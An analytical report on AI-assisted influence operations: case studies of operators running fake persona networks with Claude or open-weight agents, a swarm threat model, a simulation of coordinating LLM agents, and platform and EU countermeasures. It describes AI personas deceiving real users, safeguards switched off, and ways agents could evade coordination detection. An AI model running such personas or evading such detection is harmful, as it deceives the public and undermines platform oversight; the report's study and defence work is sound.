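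The amount of output is therefore a poor guide to how autonomous a system is. Anthropic describes a lone operator in Bangladesh who used a program to request fake news from Claude in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. It produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches, and a second program scheduled the resulting videos for posting on YouTube. The system needed little human attention, but Anthropic reports nothing to suggest that it adapted to viewers' responses.

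Many operations still use people for that step. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes users, probably in China, who asked ChatGPT to write posts in the voices of various Americans. PRISONBREAK, the network that urged Iranians to revolt, probably used people too, since its accounts were active mostly during working hours.

### The model that decided when to like a post

The clearest example of a central program is a for-hire operation that Anthropic exposed in April 2025 in *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude*. The operator ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, each with its own political leanings. Claude decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a particular post, based on what the client wanted. It also wrote the comments, drafted prompts for image generators and evaluated the resulting images.

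The clients were all outside the United States. Candid.Technology's *Anthropic’s Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas* reports that the personas supported or undermined European, Iranian, Kenyan and Emirati interests, and used humour to answer accusations that they were bots. Anthropic thought the messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns but couldn't confirm that a state was involved.

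The option to ignore a post may have mattered as much as the comments. A persona that ignores most posts and likes only what its supposed owner would like behaves more like a person than a bot that reposts whatever its operator feeds it. Selective likes might also help X's system group the persona with real users, though Anthropic didn't measure this.

Anthropic reports that the operation engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. This seems to count people the personas approached, not people who answered, so it measures the operation's activity. If the figure was 20,000, each persona approached about 200 accounts on average. Nothing went viral, although the operator seems to have preferred steady, moderate engagement to a single big success.

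Central control can also be much cruder. The Istanbul company used Claude to build a system for about 1,000 fake X accounts, with a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive. One request was for a million views for Malaysia's prime minister. Anthropic found no evidence that this campaign reached authentic communities.

### Agents on open-weight models

Anthropic could ban these operators because their systems depended on its model. An operator who runs an open-weight model on private computers doesn't risk such a ban. In September 2026, Frenkel and colleagues reported in the New York Times that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built agents on Chinese open-weight models.

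*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), which reprints much of the article, describes hundreds of AI agents that opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts and coordinated their messages. In most cases, the operators had switched off the safeguards that would normally make a model refuse such requests. US officials said it was one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. Investigators concluded that states were behind the Chinese and Iranian campaigns and traced two Israeli ones to private companies.

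Most of this comes from anonymous officials and researchers, who also called the campaigns crude. They make a good case that agents ran the campaigns, but they don't show that the agents learned from one another. "Coordinated" could mean that the agents all followed one plan.

The Iranian campaign had nearly 80,000 followers. Its personas posed as ordinary Americans in large cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and posted memes and attacks on Republicans. This description closely matches the US-facing Iranian network in Meta's August report, which had 79,400 Instagram followers. If they are the same network, Meta removed only 35 accounts, few enough for a small team to run by hand. Meta says that AI generated some of that network's content but doesn't mention agents. US officials may know more than Meta published, but the follower count isn't good evidence that agents can build an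 audience by themselves.

One of the Israeli companies was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded in 2023 by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. A US security official said its agents had created thousands of accounts, which commented on the Israeli election due in October 2026 and posted for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

The firm's co-founder, Maor Sellek, gave a different account. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, which summarises the investigation, reports him saying that IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and used agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek to run them. The agents left comments to increase engagement but weren't very successful. If this is right, the officials were wrong that agents opened the accounts, which was one of the most novel parts of their description. The roughly 9,000 accounts that didn't work would have cost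 little at the prices in the previous section.

The experiment took place among real people discussing an actual vote. Sellek says it was defensive research into how people could misuse poorly protected models, and that IntelEye doesn't run influence campaigns. Posting on both sides is consistent with a test, but also with a demonstration for customers or an attempt to inflame an argument. The report of little success also calls for some caution, because a firm accused of interfering in an election has reason to play down its results.

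Internal documents leaked to researchers at Vanderbilt University describe another company, GoLaxy in China. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that GoLaxy used a DeepSeek model to create personas and appears to have built operations for Taiwan and Hong Kong. The researchers wrote that its content "adapts in real-time". Company documents can show what a system was designed to do, but records of its posts would be better evidence that it worked.

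### How common are agents?

In its August report, Meta found generative AI in every covert influence network it described. A year earlier, it had been an occasional tactic of the best-resourced operators. Some networks used it only for profile pictures, while others used it to give a persona a matching photograph, biography, research articles and videos. A Russian network aimed at Armenia made videos of invented people who matched their profile photographs, which would previously have taken a lot of manual work.

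The closest development to agents was automated posting. The Israeli for-hire network, for example, connected its commenting accounts directly to an AI company's model. Meta called this sort of automation perhaps the most technically significant change it had seen, but said in the same report that it had not yet seen attackers use agents "extensively at scale". The New York Times investigation, which described a handful of crude campaigns, is consistent with that.

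Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a contractor's analysis of X, also suggests that agents are uncommon. Russian and Chinese fake accounts halved their posting between 2024 and 2026, while each country kept between 5,000 and 11,000 accounts active. The company concludes that operators aren't widely using agents to create accounts and probably use AI to improve their posts instead. But its count would miss any agent mistaken for a real person.

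*Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarises Anthropic's tests of whether Claude Mythos Preview could run an influence campaign itself. The model did better than earlier ones but needed substantial human direction for most steps. It couldn't effectively manage a network of personas or coordinate their posts alone. The fully trained version refused both test scenarios and met almost none of the 70 criteria in each. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so these results don't establish what the best models could do by late 2026.

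The table places the main cases by what seems to have decided an account's next action.

| Case | What decided the next action | Closest degree |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese users posing as Americans | People | AI writes, people post |
| PRISONBREAK | Probably people | AI writes, people post |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | A fixed schedule | AI writes, a timer posts |
| Platform aimed at Malaysia | Software with adjustable targets | Central program |
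| Israeli for-hire network | Apparently a program that requested comments | Central program |
| About 100 personas in 2025 | One model for all of them | Central program |
| GoLaxy | Unclear | Central program or agents |
| IntelEye | Agents using bought accounts | Agents, but no evidence of mutual adaptation |
| Chinese and Iranian campaigns | Agents, according to US officials | Agents, but no evidence of mutual adaptation |

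### The argument about swarms

*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, which appeared in Science in 2026, argues that groups of agents could do much more than this. It describes a swarm that would work roughly as follows:

1. Each persona keeps the same identity and remembers past conversations, so it can stay in a community for months.
2. The agents share what they learn, either among themselves or through a central program that updates them periodically.
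3. They map who talks to whom and adapt their tone and arguments to each community.
4. They try different messages, measure which gain the most reach, and spread the successful ones through the network.
5. Readers see what looks like a genuine consensus.

The main difference from older bots is that these agents can remember what people tell them and share it across accounts. If a woman tells one persona that her brother is at the front, another could bring up the treatment of soldiers' families with her a week later, and she would have no obvious reason to connect the two conversations.

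The article predicts that swarms may run "millions of micro-A/B tests", in which different people see different versions of a message. Such tests need an audience. A common rule of thumb for comparing two versions is:

views needed for each version = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average share of viewers who react, and d is the difference in that share between the two wordings. If 1% of viewers react to one wording and 2% to the other, p is 0.015 and d is 0.01, so each wording needs about 2,400 views. If the rates are 1% and 1.2%, each needs about 43,500 views.

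The Iranian accounts that posed as Latinos typically had 150 to 350 views per post. At 250 views, the operator would need about 10 posts per wording to detect the larger difference and about 174 to detect the smaller one. A million tests of the larger difference would take around 4.7 billion views. Operators would need fewer views if they tested several features at once or accepted less certainty, but they would still learn slowly if few people saw their posts. Such testing would help most on TikTok or for personas that already have followers.

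According to the article, any harm to democracy would depend on how platforms, media and governments respond, and growing public scepticism could limit the effects. The individual technologies exist, but the evidence for the complete mechanism comes mainly from laboratories.

### Ten agents with a common goal

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, built a small simulated version of X to see whether agents would coordinate without a person directing them. Ten agents had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag that only they knew at the start. Another 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of them were sympathetic to the campaign and half were opposed.

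All 50 agents used the same open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B. In each of 50 rounds, they received recommended posts and could post, comment, repost or follow. The researchers compared three arrangements, running each three times. In the first, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also reviewed their results every five rounds and suggested strategies, and a separate agent listed the five most popular suggestions.

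| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' reposts that were of teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | Not applicable |
| Similarity of text | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity of reposts | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Reposts by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | Not applicable |
| Comments by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | Not applicable |

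Even the agents that knew only their goal mostly reposted their teammates. If they had picked accounts at random, teammates would have made up about 18% of their reposts, since each agent had nine teammates among the 49 other agents. The hashtag may explain much of this preference, because it let teammates recognise each other. The similarity of their text is also less surprising than it looks, since the ten teammates were copies of one model with nearly the same instructions.

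Orlando and colleagues concluded that telling agents who their teammates are can produce almost as much coordination as joint planning. Their results fit this conclusion, but the paper is inconsistent about what the agents were told. The main text says they received no explicit guidelines for coordinating, while the appendix says the prompt naming the teammates added "explicit instructions for coordination". The extra coordination may therefore have come from the instructions rather than the names.

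Better coordination brought the campaign about 59% more reposts from ordinary agents, but not more comments or a broader audience. The ordinary agents were also language models, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react. It used only one model, one hashtag and three runs of each arrangement, so it shows that agents can organise themselves this way, but not how often they would on a real platform.

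### Mali and Ethiopia

In October 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues reported "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. Schroeder was also lead author of the Science article, so this conclusion doesn't come from a critic of the swarm argument. The researchers expect mixed operations first, in which AI supplies volume, translation and different wordings, while people supply local knowledge, credibility and established accounts.

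It examines two countries where conflict has already shaped online debate. In Mali, the army, Tuareg-led movements, the jihadist group JNIM, foreign governments and contractors all promote their own versions of the fighting. Citizens often report events before anyone can check them. In one survey, about 68% of journalists and other media workers were concerned about censorship or censored themselves.

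Agents could imitate these citizen reporters, but the paper doesn't document any that did. It focuses on Mali because conditions there seemed especially favourable to AI-enabled manipulation. The lack of a known case is therefore weak evidence that swarms are rare, though few researchers may be looking for them there.

In Ethiopia, people already do many of the jobs an AI swarm might take over. During the civil war of 2020 to 2022, the government and its supporters, including some in the diaspora, campaigned on Twitter to build support at home and resist pressure from abroad. Schroeder and colleagues cite later research on a government-organised "media army" and paid influencers. Since the war, AI-generated images, videos, voices and music on X and TikTok have promoted Ethiopia's claim to Red Sea access. Former officials and pro-government accounts shared some of this material, so it fits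 the simplest arrangement, in which AI makes the content and people post it.

Operators could be slower to adopt AI agents for campaigns in African languages, because models generally perform worse in them than in English. A model can write a grammatical sentence in Amharic or Tigrinya and still get a historical reference wrong. But moderators' tools for finding hate speech and coordinated accounts have the same weakness, so it doesn't clearly favour operators or moderators.

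Low internet access also limits how many people these accounts can reach directly. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 36% of people in its Africa region were online in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. But journalists, officials and people abroad are more likely to be online, and they can pass a claim on to radio audiences who never see the account that started it.

### Which traces agents would leave

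Many similarity methods rely on identical text and fixed timing, the signals that agents could weaken most easily. Agents can vary their wording and respond to events instead of following a timetable.

Operators with AI don't always take advantage of this. On 11 September 2025, the French advertising agency's invented news sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The agency had changed the tone for different regions, but Anthropic still recognised the articles as coordinated.

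Shared targets may be harder to hide than shared wording, because accounts with the same task will tend to repost the same messages or reply to the same people. In the simulation, the campaign agents' reposts overlapped about three times as much as those of ordinary agents, and the overlap grew as they coordinated better. An operator may therefore have to accept a less effective network to keep it inconspicuous.

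Infrastructure and purchased accounts leave traces that don't depend on what an agent writes. The French agency's roughly 70 sites shared a technical identifier that tied them to one account, and its operators had created most of their fake X accounts in June and July 2025. A bulk purchase like IntelEye's could leave a similar cluster of accounts that share a seller or creation period. Account age may become less useful, though, since Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts from Pakistan that it believes someone was storing for later use.

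Meta says it found all the networks in its August report through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts, even though the networks used AI. This is good evidence that such signals still work against some operations, but it can't show how many others went undetected.

The simulation doesn't fill this gap because its agents had no instructions to avoid detection. In a stronger test, researchers would tell some groups of agents to coordinate while appearing independent, and investigators would try to find them among ordinary accounts without knowing how many there were.

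Schroeder and colleagues also suggest looking at whether personas stay consistent, how they respond to correction, and whether other accounts take over the work of those a platform removes. Human staff could reassign work in the same way, so a quick recovery after a takedown would show only that a network was organised. Investigators would need other evidence, such as server records, to establish that agents were running it.

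## What platforms and regulators do, and how operators adapt

A platform can act against a network when the network opens accounts, when the platform counts those accounts' reactions, ranks posts or displays them, and after investigators have traced the network. Each defence also affects some genuine users. Companies publish many figures on what they remove but almost none on how many people would otherwise have seen it, so outsiders usually have to infer the effect on reach.

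### Opening an account

If X charged €1 to open an account, the AI-written campaign in the earlier budget would cost €8,713 instead of €6,283, a rise of 39%, because the operator goes through 2,430 accounts to keep 1,000 running for a month. A government could easily afford that, but a company selling fake likes for a fraction of a cent would struggle. The fee would also keep out people whose bank cards don't work abroad, which could exclude many users in Iran and Gaza.

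An identity check is harder to get around with money alone. But a dissident in Tehran has good reason not to show a passport to a social media company, and the check is only useful if it confirms who runs the account. Twitter's blue tick once meant that the company had confirmed this, but X sells the tick to subscribers. UKE's *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), a notice from Poland's communications regulator, explains that EU law doesn't require platforms to verify users but forbids them to give the false impression that they have.

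Operators can avoid both defences by using existing accounts, such as the stockpile from Pakistan described in the previous section. Meta also found a Russian network that prepared Facebook Pages for Hungary's 2026 election months in advance. Some of the Pages posted real news at first, and the operators renamed the Pages at the same time just before the campaign. The Pages had about 15,200 followers when Meta removed them ahead of the vote.

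### Counting reactions

Platforms can also let fake accounts in but give their reactions less weight. On X, a post seems to gain another way to reach strangers once it has 32 likes. If X counted a like from a month-old account as a tenth of a normal one, a network of such accounts would need 320 likes instead of 32. The 288 extra accounts would cost less than €4 at the prices NATO's researchers found, and an operator could also wait for the accounts to age. The rule would also reduce the weight of likes from real people who joined because the war had just reached their town.

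Giving linked accounts less weight in rankings should work better than removing them. If a platform treats 320 coordinated accounts as one, buying more achieves nothing unless the operator makes them behave less alike. The operator also gets no obvious sign that the platform has found the network, whereas a takedown shows exactly which accounts need replacing.

The drawback is that sincere campaigners, such as people who posted the Quaker message about Gaza, could lose their influence on the ranking without knowing it. X's published code doesn't show whether it discounts likes in this way, and no platform appears to have published a measurement of the effect.

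### Changing what the ranking rewards

X already gives little weight to some easily faked reactions, for example by keeping strangers' reposts out of its default feed. A more ambitious option is to favour posts that people on both sides like. X uses a version of this for Community Notes, the corrections that users write under posts. A note appears only if people who have usually disagreed about earlier notes agree that it is helpful.

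A simplified feed could score each post by its approval rate in whichever of two groups likes it less. A post praising one army might please 60% of one group and 5% of the other, and score 5. A report on ceasefire talks that pleases 30% and 25% would score 25. Fake likes from the first group wouldn't raise the score of the post praising the army. An operator would need convincing accounts in both groups, which is more work but possible. The Israeli company IntelEye, for example, had agents posting both for and against Netanyahu.

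In a war, this rule could also demote accurate reports along with propaganda. For example, such a report of a massacre may get almost no approval from supporters of the army responsible. Agreement doesn't guarantee good sources either, since DFRLab found links to the Pravda network in Community Notes.

TikTok used a much blunter method shortly after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, when it stopped recommending videos and livestreams from Israel or Palestine to users in the EU. *Assessing and Mitigating Conflict-Related Online Risks* (Schwertheim, Scheuble and von Bredow, 2025) describes this restriction in its review of the risk reports that large platforms published under EU law in 2023 and 2024. None of the other platforms reviewed disclosed a restriction based on where a post came from.

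TikTok could apply the restriction without identifying any fake accounts. The restriction limited the audience of Israeli and Palestinian propagandists and of families filming from shelters alike, but networks could still post from third countries unaffected. TikTok didn't explain how it had weighed the restriction against freedom of expression. It reported removing 3.1 million videos and 140,000 livestreams linked to the war, but these figures don't measure how much the restriction reduced exposure to manipulation.

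### Labels

Since November 2025, X profiles have shown the country or region where X believes an account is based. A label like this can expose someone who claims to be in Texas while posting from another continent, but only if somebody checks it. A Florida newspaper ran a column by "Ervin B. Hoskins", the invented American columnist, even though Instagram listed his account as based in Iran.

Operators can also disguise an account's location. The Iranian network that Meta removed for posing as American activists connected only through internet addresses in the United States and Canada, so a label based on those addresses would have supported the deception. A genuine user in Tehran may appear to be abroad because they have to get around Iran's block on X. During an uprising or an air raid, the label could therefore lead readers to distrust a real witness or believe a fake one.

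Labels on state media address a different problem, because those outlets don't hide who they are. Twitter labelled state-affiliated media until April 2023, but readers got no warning when an unlabelled site copied an RT article.

### Takedowns and their mistakes

Takedowns hurt operators most when they remove personas with real followers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) presents the removal of an Iranian network in late 2025 as a success because it came before the network could build an authentic audience. The network had 41,000 Instagram followers but minimal engagement from real users.

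In the same reports, Meta says it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of the content people produce on Facebook and Instagram. People produce hundreds of billions of items a quarter. If the total were 300 billion, that rate would allow up to 300 million mistakes in three months. The figure is a share of everything posted, not of everything removed, so it doesn't show how often a removal is wrong. It also covers content rather than accounts, and doesn't separate posts about wars.

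### How Doppelganger changed

Doppelganger, the Russian campaign that Meta first exposed in 2022, began with copies of European news sites and used disposable accounts and adverts on social media to send readers to them. The EU sanctioned the Social Design Agency, its partner company Structura and ANO Dialog in July 2023. The United States sanctioned the Social Design Agency and Structura in March 2024, and the US Justice Department seized 32 of the campaign's web domains that September.

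None of this ended the operation. Sanctions can make it harder to pay for hosting and adverts abroad, but Russian government clients can still pay a Russian contractor.

In 2023 and 2024, the campaign's adverts led through chains of redirects to a page that appeared only to visitors in the target countries. By late 2024, the operators had switched to large numbers of crude image adverts without links on Meta's platforms. Meta says its systems usually block these before anyone sees them.

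This is the best evidence that the defences hampered Doppelganger, because an advert without a link can't take a reader to a fake newspaper. It isn't clear why the operators kept going. They may be paid by volume, or think the few adverts that get through are worth the effort. Meta doesn't say how many adverts they submitted or how many people saw one, so outsiders can't calculate how much reach the campaign lost. The campaign also posts on other platforms, where Meta's blocking has no effect.

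In late January 2026, the adverts stopped for more than a month. The operators resumed them in March with a new target, Hungary, where they attacked the opposition Tisza party before the election. In late May they went back to targeting France and Germany, but not Israel, which they had also targeted before. Meta doesn't explain the pause. New instructions from a client would account for it at least as well as pressure from Meta, since the operators didn't change their methods when they returned.

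Meanwhile, the organisations behind Doppelganger set up smaller campaigns. The table shows the three for which Meta gives figures.

| Run by | Audience | Removed | Page followers | Instagram followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Design Agency | EU and Ukraine | 14 accounts, 7 Pages | 1,300 | Not given |
| ANO Dialog | Armenia and Armenians abroad | 38 accounts, 13 Pages | 9,600 | 10,400 |
| ANO Dialog and a Russian PR firm | Moldova, the US, Ukraine and several African countries | 83 accounts, 58 Pages, 3 Groups | 8,000 | 900 |

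Operators can return to a method even after platforms have learned to recognise it, as the Social Design Agency's campaign did with fake news brands and redirects. The Armenian campaign promoted real news articles that suited its aims, as well as its own invented outlets.

The third campaign ran opinion polls with leading questions, some under the name of a fictitious research institute, and advertised the results as reliable statistics. In the United States, it placed favourable coverage of the Kremlin envoy Kirill Dmitriev on websites that publish articles for money. It also paid to promote genuine Reuters and Politico articles about him, and surveyed Americans on whether they viewed him positively. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with the Reuters article, because the deception was in who promoted it.

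Together, the three campaigns had at most about 30,200 followers. Another Russian-linked network, run through freelancers in France and Spain, had about 189,600. To avoid Meta's rules on political advertising, it advertised patriotic but non-political posts, then showed political ones to people who had followed its Pages. It spent around $21,400 on adverts, or 11 cents per follower if the adverts brought in all of them. The invented think tank described in the first section spent $6,400 and had no more than about 400 followers, which is at least $16 per follower.

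The advertising rule may therefore have pushed the operators in France and Spain towards a more effective method, since followers see later posts without further payment. Meta concludes that constant pressure reduces the quality and reach of such campaigns, but also says that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". Its report supports the second claim well. It supports the first with examples of cruder adverts and small followings, but does not measure reach before and after.

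### The EU's Digital Services Act

The strictest rules in the Digital Services Act apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these companies must assess how their services contribute to systemic risks such as threats to public security, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. The assessment must consider "inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service", according to legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*. This covers bot networks, though the duty sets no limit on how much fake activity a platform may have.

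The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, warns that recommender systems can spread harmful misinformation in armed conflicts before anyone flags it. It also relays concerns about botnets run from outside the EU. But its report summarises what companies and civil society groups have said and doesn't yet identify which countermeasures work best.

The companies' own assessments vary greatly. Schwertheim and colleagues found that TikTok described a six-phase crisis procedure and reported how quickly it acted after 7 October. Facebook and Instagram said that events such as wars, protests and elections trigger their crisis procedures, but did not say how serious an event has to be or how the procedures change recommendations. LinkedIn argued that its professional focus and slower spread of posts made such risks unlikely. None of the platforms systematically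 reported whether its measures had reduced the reach of harmful posts.

The Act also has an emergency procedure, which EU negotiators added in March 2022, weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. DSA Observatory's *The DSA’s crisis approach* explains how it works:

1. Extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or health in the EU, or in a significant part of it.
2. The Board recommends action.
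3. The European Commission can require large platforms to assess whether they contribute significantly to the threat, to limit that contribution and to report back.
4. The platforms choose specific measures, such as changes to their recommenders, for a period of up to three months. The Commission can order them to review or stop a measure.

A war outside the EU qualifies only if it threatens the EU, so the procedure offers little to people in Gaza or Tehran. After 7 October, the Commission relied on its ordinary powers. It asked Meta and TikTok how they were handling the crisis and opened a formal case against X, its first under the Act.

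### What happened in the case against X

*European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) reports that the case began on 18 December 2023 and led to a fine on 5 December 2025, almost two years later. By then, the war that prompted the case had gone through several ceasefires and resumptions of fighting.

eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* lists the three breaches found in the decision: the misleading blue tick, an inadequate public archive of adverts, and poor access to public data for researchers. All three affect how easily people can recognise or study manipulation, but none establishes that X let fake accounts influence its ranking.

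That question is still open. In January 2026, the European Commission extended its investigation into how X manages the risks of its recommender (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

In July, the Commission accepted X's plan to improve its advert archive and researchers' access, although the Board had judged the plan insufficient. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has six months to carry out the plan, followed by an independent audit. Researchers may therefore not know until 2027 whether access has improved. Leibniz-HBI's *EU Proceedings Against X* cites media reports that X submitted proposals on the blue tick by the deadline.

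The Commission has acted against other recommenders and feeds, but over different harms. In July 2026, it issued preliminary findings that features such as infinite scroll on Facebook and Instagram harm minors, according to EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that studies disinformation. In November it told TikTok to change its feed because of risks to children and vulnerable users. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". A feed that depends less on engagement might also be harder for bots to exploit, but these cases weren't designed to test that.

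The Act now also covers ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated as a very large search engine, so OpenAI must assess risks such as manipulated search results. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) also reports that Reporters Without Borders found most mainstream chatbots will retrieve material from sanctioned Russian state media if a user asks for it.

### What platforms stopped publishing

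Outsiders have less information for judging these defences than they had in 2022. X ended free access to its data, Meta closed CrowdTangle, and X doesn't appear to have released a new archive of state-backed accounts since Musk bought the company. In 2026, Meta went from publishing four integrity reports a year to two. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the EU's transparency reporting requirements as a reason for the change.

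Some companies have also dropped earlier commitments from their reports. Digital Watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports* found that LinkedIn's 2025 report no longer mentioned its earlier commitments on civic integrity, while TikTok said more than before about elections and fact-checking. Bernard (2025), in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*, writes that these reports came at a time of growing tension between the EU and American platforms.

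A missing promise doesn't prove that a company has stopped enforcing a rule. But EFCSN's *Platforms recognize that disinformation is a big systemic risk* (2025), from a network of European fact-checkers, argues that platforms have retreated, some openly and some quietly. Schwertheim and colleagues also cite research from 2024 in which Russian state-linked outlets and other known sources of disinformation earned advertising money on platforms whose policies still banned it.

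### Could these powers silence genuine wartime speech?

Civil society groups raised this objection before the crisis procedure became law. In April 2022, Access Now's *Civil Society To EU* warned that the procedure would allow far-reaching restrictions on expression and access to information. The draft let the Commission declare an emergency by itself, with no time limit. Legislators responded by requiring a recommendation from the Board and adding the three-month limit.

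The law's definition of a crisis is broad enough to include "emerging conflicts". The law also suggests promoting reliable information but, as the DSA Observatory points out, doesn't settle who decides what is reliable. The intended sources are EU governments and other trusted bodies, but an official source is a poor test of accuracy, because officials get things wrong in wartime and some lie. Israel's foreign minister, for example, reposted the fake video of the strike on Evin Prison.

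The US government has likened the Act to censorship. In reply, the Board's first report, from November 2025, stressed that companies can also restrict speech by removing too much. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* calls that argument tactical, but evidence supports it. Human Rights Watch documented more than 1,050 cases after October 2023 in which Facebook and Instagram removed or restricted what it judged to be lawful support for Palestinians. This suggests that limiting regulators' powers wouldn't be enough to protect wartime speech. But it doesn't show that those powers are safe, since a company that fears a fine may remove even more.

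The Act protects users mainly by requiring platforms to give reasons for their decisions, handle complaints and let users take disputes to an independent body. EU DisinfoLab reports that such bodies have handled more than 30,000 cases, but the total doesn't show how many users won, how long they waited or how many cases concerned a war. An appeal that succeeds after three weeks is little use to someone who was trying to warn neighbours about shelling. Platforms must give reasons for reducing a post's visibility as well as for deleting it, but they probably wouldn't tell users that their likes no longer count.

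Removal can also destroy evidence. Mnemonic, which archives material on human rights abuses, has had to save its own copies of hundreds of thousands of videos and other records from Syria's war. Schwertheim and colleagues recommend that platforms keep a secure copy of removed posts that investigators might need. This would preserve a video of a war crime for a court even if the platform was right to remove it from people's feeds.
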